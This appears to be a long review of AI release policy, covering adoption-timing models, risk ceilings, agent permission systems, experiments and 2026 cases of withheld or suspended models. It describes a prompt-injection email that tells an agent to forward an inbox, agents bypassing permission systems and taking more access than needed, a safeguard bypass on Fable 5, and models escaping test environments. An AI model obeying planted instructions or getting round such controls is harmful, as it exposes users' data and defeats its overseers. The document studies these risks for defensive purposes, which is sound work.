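In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if damages are large. With growth of 4% instead of 3%, the expected losses in the example rise to 7.2 and 16, while the gain from switching today is still 10. In the delay formula, by contrast, faster growth increases the loss from a delay. The results differ because the formula keeps users permanently behind the frontier, whereas in the model the technology keeps developing during the delay and a sector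 that switches late gets it at its current quality.

Without regulation, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the most damaging uses can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxes set separately for each sector can correct both problems completely. A uniform rule helps but is generally not enough. In the example of the two firms, if neither cares about the damage, a tax below 10 a year stops neither and a tax above 10 stops both. When regulators cannot tax each sector separately, they can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

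A delay before release applies uniformly, so a shop waits as long as a power company. Permission tiers and vetted access are closer to the policy the model supports, since they can hold back dangerous uses while letting others go ahead.

Rules can also change how much firms spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. A mandatory minimum safety level makes the supplier and its customers invest more in safety, but a strict one cuts their profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

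When disasters are rare, we learn little about whether a technology is harmful just by waiting. With the numbers above, one month without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is harmful from 20% to 19.97%, and ten years without one lower it to 17%. A sixty-day review therefore needs a better justification than the passage of time, most obviously that someone uses the period for testing.

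### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this one assumption and recommends nearly the opposite. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, half adoption has an even chance of revealing it, and a regulator that allows no adoption learns nothing from the delay.

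Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% of the first. Without any learning, use is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the probability is 30%. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But it also reveals the truth. There is a 70% chance that the technology is harmless, in which case people go on using it and gain 1 in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The total is +0.43, so it is worth taking a loss at first in order to find out. In this example early adoption pays as long as the probability of harm is below 39%. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the general formula for this limit with a sign error. The payoffs in the proof give 39%.)

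All of this depends on being able to stop adoption, because discovering the harm in the second period is much less useful if adoption is irreversible. Gans compares first-period adoption with what a regulator would choose if no learning were possible. Here, a regulator is optimistic if they would adopt the technology based on present beliefs, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How people learn about harm | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
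|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans argues that laboratory learning works best for products that behave in the world much as they did in the test, such as drugs and building materials, and works badly when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a test might show that AI makes it easier to cheat on exams but fail to show that students later learn more by using it as a tutor.

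Which assumption fits AI probably depends on the harm. Before release, testers can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a pathogen, which nobody should want to learn through use, but they cannot check how it will affect schools or the job market. The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a test revealed the danger, as supporters of testing would hope, but also caused the damage.

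*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that rules applied after the fact, particularly liability, do better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. This result fits cases where people learn by using a technology and can repair the damage it causes. It is much less reassuring about a disaster that costs more than the responsible company owns.

### An adjustable speed limit

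People probably learn about real technologies both by using them at larger scale and by waiting, and a regulator may not know which matters more. Koh and Sanguanmoo built their model for this situation. In it, a company raises the scale of a technology over time and can never lower it. The company learns in both ways, possibly in ways the regulator cannot see, and always knows at least as much as the regulator. It also gives less weight to the harm than society would, or keeps an outsized share of the gains.

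Their recommended rule is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period the regulator caps the scale the company may reach, and the company is free to choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It adjusts the cap as new information arrives from wider use or the passage of time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society can expect to do at least as well under this rule as if the regulator steered the technology directly. This holds however the company learns, and no other rule guarantees more in the worst case. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, it goes slower than the limit allows only if it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and then society gains from the caution too. The company's private knowledge can therefore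 help society but cannot hurt it. They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, the regulator never has a reason to abandon the rule partway through, and that no other rule with the same guarantee has this property.

The guarantee covers a single company and a technology that turns out either good or bad. The regulator must be able to see how widely the company is using the technology and enforce the cap. The theorem does not cover a company that is more cautious than society, for instance because it fears lawsuits, but a cap could not make such a company go faster. The model also leaves out rivals that ignore the cap. The theorem does not give a number for the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where it should be and who should set it. They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, since stronger models had not caused significant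 harm and continued scaling had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

A fixed sixty-day wait cannot adapt to what the regulator learns. A regulator who learns on the tenth day that a model is harmless would want to waive the other fifty, and one who finds a serious flaw on the fifty-ninth would want to extend the wait. Staged release adapts better if each expansion depends on what the last stage revealed. Capability reports are therefore more useful than they look on their own, because a limit can adapt only to information the regulator has.

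### How much risk growth can justify

The models so far treat disaster as a loss of output. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a worse case, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's summary, whether to use AI then depends crucially on the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether wellbeing from consumption has an upper limit.

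A simplified calculation, with invented inputs rather than Jones's, shows why these matter so much. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, death is worth zero, and AI would make everyone ten times richer.

- With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, about 0.7. A tenfold rise takes a year of life from 6 to 8.3. People should accept AI if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%.
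- With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no income can lift a year of life above 7. A tenfold rise takes it from 6 to 6.9, and the acceptable risk drops to 13%.

If AI made people a thousand or a million times richer, the acceptable risk would keep rising in the first case but could never exceed one in seven in the second. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about how much risk to accept because they value wealth differently.

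These figures compare having AI with never having it. A release rule only delays AI, so people give up much less. In the more cautious case, a person with forty years to live would lose a sixth of a year's gain, or 0.15 units, from a two-month delay. Extinction would lose them forty years at 6.9 units each, or 276. The delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.15/276, about one in 1,800. With a coefficient of 1, the threshold is about one in 870. Someone who would accept a 13% risk of extinction for the sake of AI should still want a two-month delay that reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

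If AI would also cure diseases, delaying it would mean lost lives as well as lost income, so the delay would have to reduce risk by more to make up for both.

Calculations about pauses are also easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (TomHoulden, 2024) extended Jones's model to the choice of how long to pause. In August 2025 the author announced that a coding error had produced solutions that were best only among nearby alternatives. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some settings.

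### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Time can also be valuable because researchers use it to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan builds a model around that work. Gan starts from four options for slowing the leading American companies, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026:

- a temporary pause on improving models, with all computing power going to customers
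- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable
- a requirement to do AI research with older models, for example nine months old
- a cap on each company's risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors making the estimate.

Only the cap resembles the audits in current laws and bills, and it assumes that an assessor can give a monthly figure for the risk.

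Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling of this kind and a deadline. The *ceiling* limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as humans irreversibly losing control of AI. The *deadline* requires each level of capability to arrive no more than twelve months later than it would at full speed. It represents competition from a foreign rival, which might overtake if the delay were longer.

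In the model a company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. The hazard at any moment is

(danger of the current model + danger of moving to the next one) × e^(−S),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to *S* halves the hazard of every later model. The unknown is how much knowledge a month of safety research produces, which Gan calls its productivity. Nobody has measured it.

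The numbers come from a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 12 more than at full speed. The promises to stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline are therefore incompatible if safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumed.

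This is only a minimum, because the company also has to develop the models. Gan's solution is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for twelve months, then follow the original 18-month path one year late. In this scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so the same development work takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

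At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% for full speed is based on the higher, assumed productivity, at which the plan would leave only a 2% chance. Customers receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. The five-year loss looks small because the value of services grows so fast that the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year total.

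Gan assumes that the company's computing power would double every six months whatever the rule, even during thirty months without customers, and does not model who would pay for that growth. If a regulator knew that productivity was no lower than the assumed value, it could require only 7.5 months of learning and let the company keep serving customers during development. The five-year loss would then be 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half of the two-year value and the risk would be 8%.

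A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers taking the extra computing power for safety from customers without slowing development. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had in the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. On these assumptions, society can gain a good deal of safety without delaying any new capability, though much less than under the longer plan.

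The 18 months, the 75% risk and the rival's year are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says explicitly that they are not estimates. The assumed productivity also rests on a judgment that a system of outside risk assessment would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan notes that the Samotsvety forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5–10%. A lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% limits unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

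Staying under the ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk. A hazard just below it for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The 8% figure comes from simulating one plan that keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period.

Slowing down can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model and has no better protection against it. In that case, Gan's version of the minimum shares adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the requirement to use older models adds 16.8.

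Gan's plan slows development as well as deployment, so a release review alone would not implement it. In this model, a sixty-day wait would reduce the hazard only if the company moved computing power into safety research, or if the release itself accounted for much of the danger.

### What would have to be measured

The benefits lost to a delay depend on how much of the growth in benefits comes from new releases alone. Researchers cannot determine this from adoption figures. But when a model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June 2026, they can see how much its users lose by switching to the next-best one.

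The benefits lost to a tool limit depend on how often honest users make the requests it blocks. AI companies could measure this from their logs, but no current law requires them to publish the result.

Choosing between Acemoglu and Lensman's advice and Gans's requires a record of whether people first discovered each harm in a test, during a limited release or after millions of people had started using the model. The record should also include how long it took to withdraw the faulty function and whether users could go back to what they did before. SB 53's confidential incident reports will not provide this information.

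How long a delay is tolerable also depends on how closely rivals follow. The break-even calculation has to rely on forecasts for the probability of a disaster, and it should use several.

The productivity of safety research may be easier to measure. A company could run the same tests for dangerous behaviour before and after a month of safety work, and check how much of the improvement remains in its next model. Models that recognise a test would distort the result, so the tests would need to resemble ordinary use. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and none of that protection fades as models improve. If half of the protection faded over the 18 months of development, the plan that starts with a year of safety research would exceed its ceiling even at the assumed productivity.

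## Controlled experiments on tool limits and on withheld access

Without the companies' logs, the best evidence on how much benefit a tool limit removes comes from experiments that give an AI agent the same tasks with and without the limit. Other experiments compare people who use stronger models, weaker models or none. These comparisons help to estimate the benefits lost to a delay and, less successfully, the harm it prevents.

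### How a permission system works

A permission system is software that checks each action an agent proposes before it happens. The agent names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. The system compares the request with its rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person.

The simplest limit is a list of tools the agent may use. A finer limit restricts the arguments the agent can give a tool, so that it can email only colleagues or make payments only below $100. Actions with serious consequences, such as deleting files, can require a person's approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two further kinds of limit, on the data a tool returns to the model and on the powers one agent passes to another.

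The checks have to run outside the model. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how its permission system handles an office task in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

1. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds it and learns that it must summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service.
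2. The agent now needs tools for reading email, looking up the Slack account and posting to it. A language model drafts new rules that allow all three. Because these rules let the agent do more than before, they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the account name, "alice". The system tightens the Slack rule so that the agent can post only to alice, which needs no approval.
4. The agent reads the recent emails. An attacker has planted a line in one of them that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so the system blocks the attempt.
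5. The agent posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

Security researchers call the attack in step 4 *prompt injection*. It can also fool the model that drafts the rules, which might then propose letting the agent send email. To guard against this, a conventional program compares the old and new rules and holds back any change that would let the agent do more. A person then approves or rejects the change, or an automatic setting accepts or rejects all such changes.

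### The same agent with and without limits

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests AI agents on simulated tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. It measures how many tasks an agent completes and how often an attacker gets the agent to carry out a harmful action.

Shi and colleagues mostly tested Progent with GPT-4o, the best performer among the models that *AgentDojo* first tested. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On another test set, Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the system accepted every proposed change to the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of changes allowed the agent to do more, so that person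 would have had little to review.

Blocking whole tools worked less well. Shi and colleagues also tried a filter that chose the tools for each task at the start and removed the rest, without limiting the arguments the agent could pass to those it kept. The agent completed fewer tasks because it sometimes lacked a tool it needed, and attackers could still misuse the tools that remained. A law that only banned certain tools would probably have the same problems.

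CaMeL, another system, takes the agent's plan from the user's request, so text the agent reads later cannot change that plan. According to Shi and colleagues, this requires changes inside the agent and affects how well it completes tasks. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, likewise find that such designs are hard to keep flexible during a task. In the office example, the user's request does not show which tools the agent will need.

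Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system therefore records what the agent has done and blocks forbidden combinations. To test the system without relying on the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step. On AgentDojo, the system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. Rules that tied the agent to its declared task cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%.

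This protection reduced task completion more than Progent's did. The agent completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks in one setting and 13.9 fewer in another. Some loss is hard to avoid because honest users need the same combinations. For example, a lawyer might want an agent to read a confidential contract and email it to the client.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, found a similar problem with AgentDojo's banking tasks. The permission system blocked all seven of the attackers' actions, but also refused a legitimate payment to a new recipient. This was only one payment in a small test, but a bank customer paying a new plumber would meet the same refusal. In separate tests, Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in tools switched on, and the model used them to bypass the permission system.

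The automatic checks took under a millisecond in both Muruaga's and Kodathala's tests, so users would not notice the delay. Drafting rules with a language model, as Progent does, takes extra computing.

Newer models resist many of these attacks without help, so a permission system can add less. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. For Anthropic's latest models, the average was 0.09% without extra safeguards and zero with them. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. But if the gap is even roughly right, the same permission tier would prevent far more harm with one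 model than with another, which would be a reason to set tiers after testing each model.

### What the test tasks leave out

Progent handles only tools that work through text. An agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen does not name a recipient or an amount for Progent to check. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in mid-2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

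A more serious gap for judging a law is that most of these tests pair an honest user with a dishonest outsider. Legal limits on tools would also target users who want to do harm, and these users would approve any action that helped them. An access tier that users cannot change could stop them, but it could also stop honest people who need the same tool. The AgentDojo experiments do not measure how much work those people would lose.

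Some evidence suggests that agents take more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. In those cases, removing the more powerful tool should have had little effect on how well the agents could do the task.

Comparing systems is difficult because researchers have no agreed way to measure the drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and added delay as well as blocked attacks.

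### People miss most dangerous requests

People are bad at approving an agent's actions, even though human approval seems the safest limit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away.

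The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
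| Model refers some actions | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. The difference between this group and the one that approved every action is statistically reliable, but the difference between it and the group with the model is not. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, so its weak result also came from their approvals.

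Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 35% let it read private messages.

Each decision in that group took about eight seconds. At that rate, a hundred prompts a day would take 13 minutes, and people would probably stop reading them long before the hundredth. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

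The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic check. Still, Anthropic's real users approve 97% of prompts. Some people turn prompts off altogether, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that this contributed to 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files.

Anthropic also reports that teams and businesses using the automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than those that do not. The users chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway. An alternative is a *sandbox*, an isolated space where the agent cannot reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

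A law that required human approval for every action would therefore take up a lot of users' time and prevent little harm. Approval may work better if people are rarely asked for it. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though part of that difference surely arises because plans are easier to disagree with.

### Older models, and chat without tools

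Withholding a new model leaves people with an older one. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured how much that matters by having more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, which took about 26 minutes each, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Participants received $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experts graded it highly.

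AI raised base earnings per minute, which depend on speed, by 81%. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by about 8%. Together, these results imply that a worker who is 81% more productive with today's model would be 67% more productive with a model a year older. A one-year delay would therefore reduce the gain from AI by 18%, and a two-month delay would reduce it by 3%. These losses are close to those given by the earlier delay formula if benefits grow by 20% a year, and far below those it gives if benefits double each year.

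This supports short delays, but only for the kind of work Merali tested, which excludes tasks that no older model can do.

The loss may also fall unevenly. In an earlier trial with 300 translators, they worked 12.3% faster when the model had been trained with ten times as much computing power (Merali 2024, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*). Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others, so they would presumably lose the most from having to use a weaker model.

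Stronger models did not improve the quality of people's work in the 2025 trial. On analytical tasks, participants with AI scored about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they used, although the best models scored above 6 when they worked alone. People were apparently making the best models' answers worse. Delaying access to stronger models reduces quality little while people work this way, but it would reduce quality more if they learned to leave good answers alone.

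All participants with AI could use it only through a text chat window. On analytical tasks, such as interpreting test results, AI increased total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that required people to use other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the increase was $0.34 a minute, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

People can therefore keep a large gain without giving a model any tools, as long as the work is mostly analysis. The trial didn't measure how much of the gain from a tool-using model would remain without the tools, because no participant had such a model. If an agent could have made the chart and sent it, restricting the agent to chat might have removed most of its value for that task. Measuring this would require randomly assigning people to use the same model with or without tools.

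### A laboratory trial with novices

There is much less experimental evidence about the harm that withholding a model prevents. The largest public trial concerns biology, where a common fear is that AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in mid-2025 on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

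Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

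Some results suggested that AI helped. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

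Restricting 2026 models might still prevent some harm, despite this trial's result. Those models are more capable than the ones in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested only novices using chat, not trained biologists or AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that might stop an amateur however capable the AI was.

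This design compares AI with the internet rather than with the next-best model, so even a much larger trial would not measure what a restriction prevents. The result also does not show how well the filters on public versions work, because the models in the trial had their *safety classifiers* (automatic filters for dangerous requests) switched off.

### Cheap limits, expensive limits and missing trials

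Automatic rules that adapt to the task and restrict a tool's arguments cause the least loss of completed work in these experiments. Progent prevented nearly all the attacks in its tests with almost no loss of completed work. Bans on whole tools and on combinations of actions cause greater losses, and requiring approval for every action is slow and unreliable.

If 40% of the benefit from AI depends on tools, as in the earlier example, and that part falls by the same percentage as completed tasks did in Muruaga's tests, users would lose 3.4–5.6% of the total benefit. Based on Merali's results, a two-month delay in release would lose them about 3%. On this rough comparison, a strict tool limit could lose users as much benefit as a short delay, although the loss would be smaller if people finished some of the blocked tasks by hand.

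A useful next experiment would give workers a 2026 model for several weeks and randomly assign their permission tiers. It should include specialists with legitimate uses for dangerous tools, and record both the requests that the limits block and the time people spend working around the limits. A similar experiment could test vetted access by measuring how long honest applicants wait and how many of them are rejected.

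## Case reports: restricted, delayed and withdrawn AI releases

In 2026, AI companies and the US government held back several of the strongest models, so there are now real cases to consider alongside the experiments. Case reports can show that an arrangement is workable or how it fails, but they can't give the average effect of a rule, because each case involves one company and nobody saw what would have happened without the restriction. The cases are also not independent, since they all began within six months and involved the same two developers.

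| Model | Restriction | People affected | Length | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No public release | Everyone except approved partners | From 7 April; the public got a filtered model of the same class after nine weeks | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full suspension | All users | 12 June to 1 July | A way around its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Full suspension | All approved partners | 14 days for about 100 US organisations, longer for others | The same |
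| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview | Everyone except customers the government approved | 26 June to 9 July | "Mythos-like" abilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | Strongest cyber functions withheld | Most users | From September, with no end date | Unaided attacks on well-defended systems |
| OpenAI's most capable models | No training, evaluation or tool use | OpenAI's own researchers | 20 September to 1 October | Escape from test environments |

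### Claude Mythos Preview and its approved partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, rather than selling it to the public. The partners could search their own code for flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before joining.

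Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two Firefox results come close to a comparison with the next-best model, although the code had changed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

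By October the partners' count had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The partners' figure covers only 33 organisations, which had released over 9,300 patches (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*), or about seven for every hundred flaws. Anthropic believes the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, but these are the company's own figures, from a survey of its partners.

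Repairs went worst in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes by 2 November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes over the previous two months. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws.

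VulnCheck calls these numbers a staggering failure, which seems too harsh because the larger figure includes candidates that no person has checked. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 flaws Anthropic counts as verified. The ledger may also be out of date, since VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Only two of those 442 are known to have helped an attacker. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it is also consistent with defenders getting to the flaws first.

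Even on the more favorable reading, people could not patch flaws as fast as the model found them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Businesses that could fix their own code did better, using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably lost defenders less than the number of discoveries suggests. Where maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, giving the model to more people would mostly have added to the backlog. The loss was larger for companies outside the programme that had capable security staff and their own code to fix. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June about 200 organisations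 had access to Mythos Preview.

How much harm the restriction prevented depends on how long attackers lacked a comparable model. On 2 June Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Just over three weeks later, an anonymous source told Axios that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. If so, the first partners' head start was about eleven weeks. Open-weight models were further behind. In July the British and American government institutes that test AI gave Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, 41 tasks in exploiting recent flaws. It never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

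The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing its data (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). If he is right about Mythos's ability, the restriction prevented little harm, but defenders without access also lost little.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and set up three levels of vetted access, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. *Red Team Access* adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Individual researchers cannot apply for it, and reviews may take weeks, during which qualifying organisations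 get Defense Access. *Specialized Access* covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each at each access level. Without special access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test included only multistage cyber operations, so most blocks at the lower levels were probably intended, and it does not show how often the filters stop ordinary defensive work.

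### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

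The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same code, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with a weaker model, and the suspension averted almost none of the harm that officials cited. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but the government has disclosed no specific national-security finding, according to the legal scholar Oren Perez in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

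On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised officials earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may be the suspension's most useful result. The new filter was probably only a modest improvement, since Anthropic says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

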